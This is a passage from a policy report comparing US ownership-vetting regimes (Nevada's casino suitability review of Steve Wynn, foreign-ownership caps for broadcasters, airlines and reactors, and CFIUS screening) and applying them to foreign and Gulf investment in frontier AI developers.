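In October 2019 the Control Board filed a five-count complaint against Steve Wynn himself. It wanted the commission to fine him and revoke his finding of suitability. Wynn argued that the finding had ended when he resigned and sold his shares, about 20 months earlier, so the regulators had no authority over him. The board replied that he had to account for what he did while under their supervision.

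The commission unanimously rejected Wynn's objection in December 2019. He went to court, and a district judge agreed with him in November 2020. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed her decision on 31 March 2022, but on a narrow procedural ground. Courts may review only the commission's final orders, and its refusal to dismiss the complaint was not final (Irving 2022, *Nev. Gaming Comm'n v. Wynn*). Anthony Cabot, a gaming law specialist, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the ruling left open whether the commission had authority over Wynn at all.

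The commission never had to decide, because on 27 July 2023 it adopted a settlement under which Wynn paid $10 million and agreed to end his ties with the state's casino industry. A state lawyer told the commission that investigators had found evidence of sexual conduct by Wynn with some subordinate employees (Fortune, 2023). But the settlement did not find him unsuitable. According to The Nevada Independent, regulators could seek that finding later if he broke its terms.

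The fine was less than half a percent of what Wynn had received for his shares. He had also paid $20 million in 2019 towards a settlement of shareholder lawsuits, according to WBUR (2023), and the company's insurers contributed another $21 million. Payments of this size are unlikely to deter a very rich owner. A law on AI developers could at least avoid the jurisdiction problem by keeping owners answerable for their conduct in office for some years after they leave.

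### Why he left

Wynn's exit is weak evidence that continuing suitability tests work. He resigned within two weeks of a newspaper report, a year before either state had finished dealing with his company. Companies not subject to suitability rules were removing accused founders just as quickly at the time. The Weinstein Company, a film studio, fired its co-founder Harvey Weinstein in October 2017, three days after the first published allegations.

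The casino rules probably added to the pressure on Wynn. The board knew that the company could lose its licences in two states if it kept him. This may also explain why he sold his shares, whereas Weinstein kept a stake in his studio. But Wynn owned only about 12 percent of his company, so he could not have outvoted the other shareholders the way founders with special voting shares can at some technology companies.

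Routine review failed because both states relied on the company to report on its own founder. Some executives had known of allegations against him for years, but they worked for him. Staff at an AI developer could be in the same position if they learned that its owner was secretly using a model for his own purposes, so a regulator would need to give them a safe way to report him directly.

In 2019, Massachusetts tried to fix part of the problem by ordering Wynn Resorts to report immediately any court or tribunal action against a person whose suitability the commission reviews. But the order doesn't cover an accusation that is settled privately before anyone files a case, as the one behind the $7.5 million settlement of 2005 appears to have been.

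## When does the law bar owners by nationality?

Congress added limits on the percentage of a broadcaster, airline or coastal shipping company that foreigners can own. Checking whether an owner is foreign is much simpler than investigating whether an owner is honest, which may take casino regulators months. Congress also banned foreign control of nuclear reactors, but it never said how large a stake amounts to control, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to decide that case by case.

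### The caps

Most of these limits have a security purpose. Congress restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters to keep foreign propaganda off the air, according to the FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026). Airlines and merchant ships carry troops and supplies in wartime, so Congress wanted Americans to own them.

| Business | Statute | Foreign limit | What counts | Can officials allow more? |
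|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any radio licence | 47 U.S.C. 310(a) | No foreign government may hold one | Holding the licence itself | No |
| Broadcasters, phone carriers and some aviation radio: stakes in the licensee | 47 U.S.C. 310(b)(3) | 20% | Equity and votes | Not for broadcasters, but yes for some phone carriers |
| The same licences: stakes in a US parent that controls the licensee | 47 U.S.C. 310(b)(4) | 25% | Equity and votes | Yes, up to 100% |
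| Airlines | 49 U.S.C. 40102(a)(15) | 25% | Votes. US citizens must also have actual control, and the president and two thirds of the directors and other managing officers must be citizens | No |
| Coastal shipping | 46 U.S.C. 50501 | 25% | Shares, votes and any other means of control | Not for a particular owner, though the government can suspend the coastal shipping rules for national defence |

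The U.S. Code's *License ownership restrictions* applies the 25 percent limit on foreign ownership of a broadcaster's parent company only if the FCC finds that refusing the licence would serve the public interest. In practice, a company must ask the FCC for permission to exceed the limit. The FCC nevertheless treated the limit as firm for broadcasters until 2013. In 2017 it let an Australian couple own a group of small radio stations outright.

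The shipping law is especially strict about nominees. Under the U.S. Code, citizens count as controlling a company only if they hold most of the shares free of any trust for a foreigner and no contract or understanding lets a foreigner direct most of the votes. BCCI's secret arrangement with First American's shareholders would have failed this test, but only if someone had discovered it.

### Counting through a chain of companies

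Foreign investors often own a stake in a company that owns a stake in another company. The FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020) explains how to calculate their share of the last company in the chain. Their equity share is the product of the percentages at each step. The same method applies to votes, except that any stake in the chain that is 50 percent or more, or that gives actual control, counts as 100 percent.

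Suppose a foreign fund owns 30 percent of a US company called Alder, and Alder owns 70 percent of Birch, which owns a television station. The fund's equity in Birch is 30 percent of 70 percent, or 21 percent. But because Alder controls Birch, its 70 percent of the votes counts as 100 percent, so the fund is treated as having 30 percent of Birch's votes. The fund is under the 25 percent limit for equity but over the 25 percent limit for votes, so Birch needs the FCC's permission. If Alder owned only 40 percent of Birch and did not control it, the fund would have 12 percent of both the equity and the votes.

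Without the special rule for votes, a foreign investor could hide control by adding companies to the chain. If an investor owns 51 percent of one company, which owns 51 percent of a second, which owns 51 percent of a third, the investor's share of the third company's equity is only about 13 percent. But the investor controls all three companies, and under the FCC's method it has 100 percent of the votes.

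The FCC treats partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) more strictly. Wiley's *FCC Reforms Foreign Ownership Rules and Filing Processes* (2026) gives the example of an investor with 10 percent of an LLC that holds all the votes in a licensee. The FCC treats the investor as also holding 100 percent of the votes, unless the LLC's agreement keeps the investor out of management. An investor kept out of management is treated as holding 10 percent of the votes, the same as its equity.

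This matters for AI developers because much of their early money comes from venture capital funds, which are usually partnerships. A foreign pension fund that invests in a US venture fund may not know what the venture fund is buying. Under the FCC's method, the pension fund would still count as a large foreign voter in the developer, unless the venture fund's lawyers had drafted the partnership agreement to avoid this.

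### The FCC's 2026 orders

The FCC adopted two orders on foreign owners in January 2026. The first, *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026), mostly wrote existing practice into the rules. For example, companies that ask to exceed the 25 percent limit must now name the trustees of any trust that holds 10 percent or more of the parent company.

The main change helps companies that break the limit by accident, which can happen when a US fund that already owns part of a company takes on foreign investors. Listed companies could already avoid punishment if they told the FCC within 10 days of finding out, then either applied for permission or got rid of the excess foreign ownership, according to Latham & Watkins' *FCC Streamlines Foreign Ownership Rules and Codifies Existing Practices* (2026). The order gives private companies the same protection.

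The second order requires many companies that hold FCC licences to declare whether a foreign adversary controls them. The adversaries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. Under the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026), holders of the most sensitive licences must answer yes or no. A second group must file only if the answer is yes, and amateur radio operators and other low-risk licensees do not have to file a first declaration.

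The definition of control is broad. The FCC presumes control when a company or citizen of an adversary country holds 10 percent of a licensee's equity or votes, even if the stake is passive. Citizens who are also US citizens or permanent residents don't count. Control can also come from board seats, contracts, a special share or an informal arrangement to act in concert. A company that thinks its 10 percent shareholder has no real power must still answer yes, then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the shareholder lacks control.

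Companies that answer yes must list everyone who holds 5 percent or more and supply a diagram of the whole ownership chain. A company that files late, incompletely or falsely can be fined or lose its licence. In most cases it first gets 30 days to fix the problem, then 15 days to explain why the FCC should not revoke the licence. But broadcasters keep their right to the older, slower hearing procedure.

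The order sets no new limit on ownership. According to Simpson Thacher's *The FCC Adopted Two New Orders That Update Foreign Investment Oversight Rules* (2026), the FCC called the reports "only the first step" and said it might later revoke some approvals. *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9* (2026) explains that the order took effect on 9 June 2026, but the duty to file could not begin until the White House budget office had reviewed it.

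A similar declaration would be easy to add to New York's disclosure statement for AI developers. The FCC's definition covers anyone who acts at an adversary's request, so it would include a nominee. But the licensee, which fills in the form, may not know that one of its investors is a nominee. The list of adversaries is also short. It does not include the United Arab Emirates, so MGX's stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI would not count.

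### Virgin America's 25 percent

US citizens must hold 75 percent of an airline's votes and also have "actual control" of it, which is a much vaguer test. The Department of Transportation considers all the circumstances to decide whether a foreigner has a substantial ability to influence what the airline does (*Order to Show Cause*, 2006). This is similar to the Federal Reserve's test of controlling influence over a bank.

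Virgin America shows how much the second test can add. Richard Branson's British Virgin Group wanted a low-cost airline in the United States. It wrote the business plan, recruited executives and arranged for new aircraft, then looked for American investors to own the airline. Virgin America applied for its certificate in December 2005.

On paper, the new airline met the limit exactly. VAI Partners, a US investment company, had 75 percent of the votes. Virgin Group and two of its executives had the other 25 percent, or 283,951 of the 1,135,804 votes. Frances Farrow, the head of Virgin's US arm, held more than half of that 25 percent through just 100 shares, which carried about 1,545 votes each.

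In December 2006 the department proposed to reject the application anyway. VAI was registered in Delaware, but Delta Air Lines had pointed out that much of VAI's money seemed to come from funds in the Cayman Islands. The department first concluded that VAI was not a US citizen, so Americans did not hold the required 75 percent of the votes. Virgin America replied that the department should have multiplied the ownership percentages along the chain of owners, as it had once done for Hawaiian Airlines.

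The department then looked at who really ran the company. Virgin Group had put up a quarter of the first $177 million and lent the airline another $53 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006). Its agreements with the airline gave it vetoes, and the airline needed Virgin's written consent to change some contracts, including aircraft leases. The American investors had options to sell their shares if the airline failed to get its certificate or missed certain targets after launch, so they had less reason to fight over how the company was run.

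The chief executive, Fred Reid, was American, but he appeared to owe his job to Branson. Travel Weekly's *DOT ruling says Virgin America is a faux American* quotes the department's objection to his "long and intricate association" with Virgin Group. VAI had appointed six of the ten directors, but this did not help because the department had decided that VAI wasn't American either.

Virgin America rewrote its application within weeks. The Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007) lists the main changes:

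- Virgin Group gave up its vetoes and some of its board seats.
- It put its 25 percent stake into a voting trust, meaning that a trustee would vote the shares. On matters where Virgin Group's interests conflicted with those of the American shareholders, the trustee had to vote in proportion to the other shareholders.
- Reid had to leave within 90 days of the airline receiving its certificate, and could stay on as a consultant for at most another 180 days.
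- The airline no longer had to pay Virgin Group royalties on any business it did without the Virgin name.
- It had to warn the department before taking any new loan from Virgin Group.

The department gave its final approval in May 2007, 17 months after the application. The changes left Virgin Group's share of the votes at about the legal limit but removed almost everything that had let it use its position to run the airline. An AI regulator could use the same list on a cloud supplier or sovereign fund that had lent a developer money, picked its chief executive and kept a veto over its contracts.

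The case also shows how competitors can exploit a vague test. Five large airlines and two pilots' unions opposed the application or demanded more documents. Some of this was useful, such as Delta's point about the Cayman Islands funds, but these airlines obviously didn't want a cheap new rival. In 2009 Alaska Airlines asked for another investigation, citing news reports about the American investors' right to sell (AviTrader, *Alaska Airlines petitions U.S. DOT to investigate Virgin America's citizenship status*, 2009). The department confirmed in January 2010 that Virgin America was still a US citizen under a new ownership structure (AviTrader, *Virgin America cleared for take off in 2010*, 2010). Alaska's parent company bought Virgin America in 2016 for $2.6 billion.

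Nobody seriously claimed that Branson was a danger to the United States. Earlier in 2006, the Department of Transportation had called some limits on foreign minority investors "unnecessary and anachronistic". It proposed to let them take part in an airline's commercial decisions, as long as Americans kept full control of safety, security and the airline's role in military transport. The department withdrew the proposal before ruling on Virgin America. A similar division of control would suit AI developers quite well, although commercial and safety decisions are harder to separate in a company whose main product is also the main source of danger.

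### Who may own a nuclear reactor

The NRC reviews every new owner of a nuclear plant, foreign or American. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may transfer a reactor licence without the NRC's written consent. The rule also covers indirect transfers, such as the sale of the company that owns the licence holder.

The NRC first considers whether the new owner has the technical skill to run the plant. This is fairly easy to show if the plant's engineers and managers are staying. The buyer then generally has to estimate the plant's operating costs for the next five years and show how it will pay them. Utilities that recover their costs through regulated electricity prices are exempt from this requirement, but every owner must show there will be enough money to dismantle the reactor safely at the end of its life.

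A financial test would make sense for AI developers too. A buyer who borrowed heavily to buy one might spend less on security or testing, and a regulator could ask in advance how the buyer planned to pay for both.

The Act also forbids the NRC to license a reactor to any company it knows or has reason to believe is owned, controlled or dominated by a foreign person, company or government. The NRC has never set a percentage of foreign ownership at which this ban applies. It asks whether a foreign investor has the power, whether or not the investor uses it, to decide matters that affect the management or operation of the plant. If so, the company can propose a negation action plan, a set of measures that keep the foreign investor away from decisions on nuclear safety and security. In 1999 the NRC let AmerGen, half-owned by British Energy, buy the working reactor at Three Mile Island on terms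 of this kind.

Two later cases show the limits of negation plans. In the first, UniStar wanted to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. UniStar began as a joint venture between the American company Constellation Energy and EDF, the electricity company controlled by the French state, but Constellation sold its half to EDF in 2010. An NRC licensing board ruled in August 2012 that UniStar could not have a licence while a foreign company owned all of it, regardless of its negation plan. The commissioners let the ruling stand in March 2013. UniStar never found an American partner and withdrew its application in 2015.

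EDF already owned 49.99 percent of the company that ran the two existing reactors on the same site, a stake the NRC had approved in 2009. Through EDF, the French state could therefore own almost half of two working reactors but not all of a third that had not been built. This follows from the wording of the law, though it is hard to see how it made anyone safer.

In the South Texas case, the foreign owner held a much smaller share but provided much more money. Nuclear Innovation North America wanted to build two reactors, South Texas 3 and 4. The American company NRG Energy owned about 90 percent of Nuclear Innovation, and Toshiba of Japan owned about 10 percent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, NRG stopped investing, and Toshiba kept the project going with loans. The NRC's staff concluded in 2013 that Toshiba's money gave it control.

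A licensing board disagreed in April 2014. It found that Toshiba's loans did not give Toshiba the power to run the company, as long as the company followed a negation plan that kept safety and security decisions with US citizens. The commissioners declined to review the decision, and the NRC issued the licences in February 2016 on the condition that the company follow the plan, but these reactors were not built either.

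The staff's view of Toshiba is more relevant to AI. A company whose other owners have stopped paying will find it very hard to refuse the one investor who still does, and a committee of American directors can't change that. The board's answer was perhaps good enough for a nuclear project that had barely started, since the NRC could look again before anyone loaded fuel, but an AI developer that depended on one foreign lender might already have a dangerous model.

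### The ADVANCE Act

In July 2024 the ADVANCE Act relaxed the reactor ban for most US allies. The ban no longer applies to owners from India or from countries that belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, when the Act became law. Those countries' governments and state-owned companies are exempt too. The NRC must still find that the licence would not harm US security or public health and safety.

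The Act keeps the old ban for owners from any OECD country that was under certain US sanctions for dealing with Russia's defence industry. This seems to cover Turkey, whose defence procurement agency the United States sanctioned in 2020 for buying Russian missiles. The ban also still applies to Chinese and Russian owners, because neither country is in the OECD.

If the Act had been in force in 2012, the NRC could have licensed Calvert Cliffs 3 with EDF as its only owner. The law now flatly bans reactor owners from most of the world and requires an individual review of owners from friendly countries.

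### Fixed limits or individual review?

The best argument for a fixed cap is that it is hard to bargain over. Skydance made promises about its political coverage while it waited for the FCC to approve its purchase of Paramount, because the FCC could refuse. The Department of Transportation cannot let a foreign investor hold a larger share of an airline's votes in return for similar promises. Only Congress can change the limit, and it has to do so in public. A fixed cap also gives investors a better idea of what is allowed before they spend any money, though even a percentage can be disputed. Virgin America had planned its voting structure precisely, but the department still found at first that US citizens held less than 75 percent of the votes, because it did not accept VAI as American.

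A cap also saves the regulator from having to guess what a buyer intends, which would be especially hard with AI developers.

The disadvantage of a cap is that it keeps out foreign money as well as foreign influence. It usually counts all foreigners together, so a Norwegian pension fund uses up part of the same allowance as a Chinese state company. This would become a problem once AI developers were listed, because their shares would change hands every day among people whose nationality the developers could not easily check. Many US airlines deal with this in their charters. If foreigners own too many shares, some of those shares lose their votes until the total is back under the limit, but the investors keep their money in the company.

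A developer could raise more foreign capital under a cap on foreign votes than under a cap on foreign equity. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 25 percent cap on equity would allow about $213 billion of foreign ownership, while a cap on votes alone would allow any amount of nonvoting stock. But Virgin Group and Toshiba had more influence than their votes gave them, because the companies they invested in needed their money. A cap on votes would therefore also need a test of actual control, which would bring back much of the delay and discretion that the cap was supposed to avoid.

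A nationality rule also would not have stopped RKO, Steve Wynn or the Musk-led group that bid for OpenAI. And an owner can sometimes change nationality. Rupert Murdoch, an Australian, became a US citizen in 1985 so he could buy American television stations. His Australian company supplied nearly all the equity. In 1995 the FCC found that the company had exceeded the 25 percent limit but let the arrangement stand.

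For AI developers, a flat ban makes most sense for the governments of adversary countries and the companies they control. Developers would lose little by forgoing their money and could put little trust in their promises, because a government can order its companies to break them. The case for a general cap on foreigners is much weaker, because it would shut out British and Japanese investors along with hostile ones, and the federal committee that screens foreign investment can already examine many of their deals individually. The ADVANCE Act's division by country is a better starting point, though Congress tied its list to OECD membership and sanctions as they stood in July 2024, and a friendly country can later become hostile.

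## How does the United States screen foreign money in AI companies?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American companies one deal at a time. It considers only whether a deal threatens national security, and the president can then block the deal or undo it years later. It has no percentage cap like the one for airlines, and it does not license owners as a casino commission does. Since 2024, state-backed funds from the Gulf have bought into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The law keeps CFIUS filings secret, so the public knows much more about those purchases than about any review of them.

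### Who reviews a deal

President Gerald Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. In 1988 Congress gave the president the power to prohibit foreign acquisitions, and in 2018 it let the committee also review some minority stakes.

The Treasury chairs CFIUS. The other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence has no vote but assesses the threat posed by each buyer. The intelligence agencies take part in the review from the start, whereas in the BCCI case the CIA knew who secretly owned First American and never told the Federal Reserve.

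### Control, and stakes that fall short of it

CFIUS regulations define control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the holder uses it. The power can come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act in concert. Like the Federal Reserve's controlling-influence test, the regulations set no minimum percentage. An investor does not gain control by buying 10 percent or less of the votes purely as a passive investment, or by holding basic protections such as a veto over the sale of the entire company.

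Any foreign purchase of control over a US business is open to review, even if the business makes shoes. Smaller stakes are open to review only if the business works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also receive at least one of these rights:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to either
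- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

The second item is stricter than the Federal Reserve's rule, which doesn't cover board observers. In other respects the test is looser, because it doesn't count financial dependence. CFIUS cannot review a foreign fund's 9 percent stake in an AI developer if the fund has none of these rights, however much the developer relies on it for the next round of funding. Qualified investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from the rules on minority stakes.

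### Is an AI developer a sensitive business?

Critical technology mostly means technology on certain US export control lists. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful AI models to its list. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and it would have made a frontier developer a critical-technology business. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. With that control set aside, model weights count as critical technology only if another export control covers them.

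Some developers probably meet the technology test because of their other work. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own AI chips with Broadcom, and the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced AI chips. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX builds rockets, which are on the US list of controlled military goods.

The personal data test is easier to meet. It covers a business that holds certain kinds of identifiable data on more than a million people, including data about their health, finances or location. A popular chatbot collects a lot of this data because people ask it about their symptoms and debts. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore almost certainly qualify, as does xAI, which also owns the social network X.

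It is odd that the law covers investments in a frontier developer because of its customers' chat logs, when the greater danger lies in its models. A developer that had trained an equally powerful model but not yet released a product might meet neither test. A foreign investor could then take a small stake and an observer's seat, and CFIUS would have no power to review the purchase.

### When investors have to file

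Most filing is voluntary. Investors file anyway because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", a promise that CFIUS will not reopen the deal unless someone lied or broke the conditions. If an investor doesn't file, CFIUS can review the deal at any time, as Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program* points out.

Filing is mandatory in two situations. The first is when an investor buys control, or a minority stake with the rights listed above, in a business whose critical technology would need an export licence to reach the investor's country. The second is when a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of an investor that is buying at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business.

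The table applies these rules to a hypothetical fund that belongs entirely to a Gulf government and buys shares in an AI developer.

| What the fund buys | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the fund file if the developer meets only the data test? | Must it file if the developer's technology needs a licence for the fund's country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of votes, no other rights | No | No | No |
| 3% of votes and an observer's seat | Yes | No | Yes |
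| 25% of votes and a board seat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60% of votes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The withdrawn control on model weights would have mattered most in the second row, where it would have required a Gulf fund with a small stake and a board seat to file.

### From filing to decision

An investor can submit a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or say it cannot reach a conclusion. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. An investigation can add up to 45 more, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances. If the committee refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide. The legal maximum for one notice is therefore 120 days.

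The process often takes longer because companies withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, lapses in government funding also caused delays, stopping the clock on active cases for more than 120 days in total.

CFIUS handled 140 declarations and 207 notices that year. It cleared 92 of the declarations and asked for a full notice on 36. It investigated 114 of the notices. Investors withdrew 61 notices, refiled 51 of them and abandoned the other 10 deals. They abandoned seven of the ten because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the parties rejected the ones it proposed. CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements, and the president prohibited two deals.

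Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) calculates that 16 percent of distinct deals filed as notices ended in conditions, abandonment or prohibition, including three that the parties dropped for commercial reasons. Bank regulators openly refuse far fewer buyers, but the comparison is rough because foreign investors who expect no trouble often file a short declaration instead of a notice, or don't file at all.

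### Conditions and prohibitions

A mitigation agreement lets a deal go ahead on binding terms. In 2025, CFIUS's terms included separate computer networks, limits on who may see sensitive technology, restrictions on communication between the investor and the company, and government approval before the investor buys more shares. Some agreements give a foreign investor's votes to a trustee, much as the Department of Transportation required of Virgin Group.

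Several of these terms would suit an AI developer. The agreement could bar the investor's staff from accessing model weights and unreleased models, and an independent auditor could check the access records. But someone would have to enforce the terms for years. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the committee monitored 234 agreements in 2025 but made only 40 site visits, down from 79 the year before. The law firm attributes the drop more to the funding lapses than to any change in policy.

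If conditions aren't enough, the president may prohibit the deal or order the investor to sell. The statute exempts his decision from judicial review, though courts can consider whether the process was fair. An investor who suspected a political motive would have a much harder time in court than ABC had against the FCC.

An order can also come years after a purchase. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter Systems, a California maker of display equipment, in 2020. President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter in July 2025. Suirui did not comply, so the Justice Department sued to enforce the order and won a preliminary injunction.

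### The Gulf stakes

MGX is the largest Gulf investor in frontier AI. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded it in 2024. By February 2026 it was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that MGX's $49 billion fund has investors from North America, Asia and Europe as well as Abu Dhabi.

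The table lists the main recent funding rounds that Gulf funds joined. Each sum is the total from all investors in the round. The last column divides that total by the company's reported valuation, which gives a rough upper limit on the stake any one investor could have bought in that round.

| Fund | Developer | Date | Size of round | Share of the company sold in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
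| MGX | OpenAI | 2025 | $40 billion | about 13% |
| MGX, as a co-leader | OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | about 14% |
| MGX, as a co-leader | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | about 8% |
| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | about 7% |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | about 7% |
| MGX and Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | about 9% |

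MGX's actual shares are certainly much smaller, because each round had many investors. Its stake in Anthropic can be roughly estimated because Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. According to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026), MGX bought more shares in the public offering and had a paper profit of about $20 billion on its whole stake by 19 November. Press reports before the listing put Anthropic's likely value between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, so the profit would equal 1 to 1.3 percent of the company. The whole stake is larger, because the profit excludes what MGX paid, but it is probably still a low single-digit percentage.

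Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. xAI's merger with SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so Humain's 1.2 percent of xAI became about 0.24 percent of the combined company, which Elon Musk controls.

Governments outside the Gulf are investing too. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign fund, co-led Anthropic's May round, and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, joined it. A rule aimed at state money in general would have to address these funds as well.

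### What the public can learn about a review

CFIUS cannot disclose that anyone has filed with it, except in limited circumstances. Its silence about MGX's purchases is therefore not evidence that it approved them or that it did not review them. The companies can announce a clearance themselves, but they have little reason to advertise that their investors needed one.

The annual report does list filings by country. Investors from the UAE filed 18 notices and 6 declarations in 2025, too many to match to any particular purchase. Qatari investors filed no notices and one declaration. Qatar's fund bought into Anthropic in September of that year, so CFIUS assessed that purchase in 2025 only if that declaration covered it. But the fund could have filed in another year, and the tables leave out deals that CFIUS considered outside its jurisdiction. If the fund received only shares, it may have had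 nothing to file.

New York's disclosure duty probably won't fill the gap either, because stakes this small are likely to fall below its thresholds.

### Anthropic's change of position

In 2024 Anthropic refused Saudi money over national security concerns. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was then selling its stake of almost 8 percent in the company, and ATIC Third International Investment, a UAE company, bought most of those shares for about $500 million. Anthropic therefore already had an Abu Dhabi investor when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in July 2025 that he would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

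Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* describes a memo, obtained by WIRED, in which Amodei said the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He admitted that taking it would probably enrich dictators and that people would call the decision hypocritical, but he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success. Gulf states could make a purely financial investment of limited scope, without gaining leverage over the company. He still opposed letting authoritarian governments host data centres and other AI infrastructure, because they could use it for military dominance or to put pressure on democracies.

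Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy for wanting to keep AI from repressive regimes while accepting one, Abu Dhabi, as a part-owner. This is mostly a moral complaint about who profits, and it would hold even if MGX never tried to influence anything.

Amodei's memo contained a stronger argument about control. According to WIRED, he conceded that the prospect of money in later rounds could give investors some soft power, which would make other requests harder to refuse. Toshiba's loans raised the same problem at South Texas. Amodei proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and refusing them if they came.

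MGX's investments in three competing developers add to the concern, because if all three want its money, it can favour whichever is most accommodating. A 2022 executive order directs CFIUS to consider whether an investor is buying up several companies in one sector, but the committee can do this only when it has jurisdiction over at least one of the purchases.

### Why small stakes may not matter

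Anthropic has a fairly strong case for accepting the money. Its founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If MGX owned 3 percent of the ordinary voting shares, it would have about 1.5 percent of the total votes on those matters, and it could not outvote the founders even if every other shareholder joined it. Under the Federal Reserve's tiers, a holding of that size would trigger no presumption of control unless it came with something like a contract to run the company.

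Anthropic's finances also weaken the argument about soft power, at least for now. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. It has committed to spend several times that amount on computing power, so it may well need outside money again, but a developer with such large reserves can turn down an investor who asks for favours.

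OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Musk's control of SpaceX also protect those companies from a small foreign shareholder. Judging by public information, the Gulf funds have access and perhaps some goodwill at all three developers, but nothing close to control. A regulator who wanted to be sure would ask to see the investment agreements, because a board observer's seat or a right to technical briefings would matter much more than whether MGX owned 2 or 3 percent.

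### The forced sale at Rain AI

CFIUS has been much stricter with Rain AI, a small California start-up that was designing chips that imitate features of the brain to run AI models on less power. Prosperity7, a venture capital fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led Rain's $25 million funding round in early 2022. Sam Altman had invested in Rain personally, and OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to buy $51 million of its chips.

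Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had forced Prosperity7 to sell its shares after a CFIUS review. Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, bought them. The government gave no public explanation.

Legal differences may partly explain why Saudi money appeared to be unacceptable in a $25 million chip round but welcome in a $20 billion model round. Advanced chip designs can fall directly under export controls, and a fund that leads a young company's financing usually receives a board seat or detailed technical information. Humain's 0.24 percent stake in SpaceX would not normally bring either.

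Policy also changed in February 2025, when President Trump's America First Investment Policy directed officials to welcome money from allies and partners and to restrict Chinese investment in strategic industries. Washington has since treated MGX as a trustworthy owner in at least one sensitive case. MGX took a stake in the joint venture formed to remove TikTok's American business from Chinese control, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). Screening that depends on a government's view of another country can change when either government changes, but investors keep the shares they already hold.

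### The fast track for known investors

The same policy called for faster reviews of investors from friendly countries. The intended beneficiaries included sovereign funds that invest in advanced technology, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In May 2025 the Treasury announced a fast-track process, the Known Investor Program, and tested it on a few frequent filers, whose names it keeps confidential. The program was still a pilot in September 2026. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, expected it to open early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast track foreign investment programme next year* (2026).

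Under the criteria proposed in February 2026, an investor must have filed at least three deals with CFIUS in the past three years and expect to file another within a year. It must not be based in an adversary country, and the list of those countries in Mondaq's *CFIUS Takes Steps To Implement A Known Investor Program* (2026) is the same as the FCC's. Past breaches of CFIUS rules would also disqualify it, as would various other ties to those countries. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the criteria do not formally require an investor to come from any particular country. A Gulf fund that files often could therefore qualify.

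Investors in the programme would answer questions about their structure, managers, regular investment partners and the limited partners in their funds (the outsiders who supply the money). They would also have to show their distance from the listed countries. Some Gulf investors could find this difficult. G42, one of MGX's founders, used Chinese equipment and began removing it in 2023 under American pressure.

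The programme is the closest CFIUS comes to vetting an owner instead of a deal, and its questions about limited partners resemble those that might have exposed BCCI's nominees. But it is meant to save time, and membership would not guarantee approval or exempt members from filing where the law requires it. Officials who studied a fund thoroughly in 2027 may look less carefully at what it buys in 2029, even though its managers or its government's alliances may have changed by then. The Treasury could reduce that risk by making members report changes promptly and by letting their status expire.

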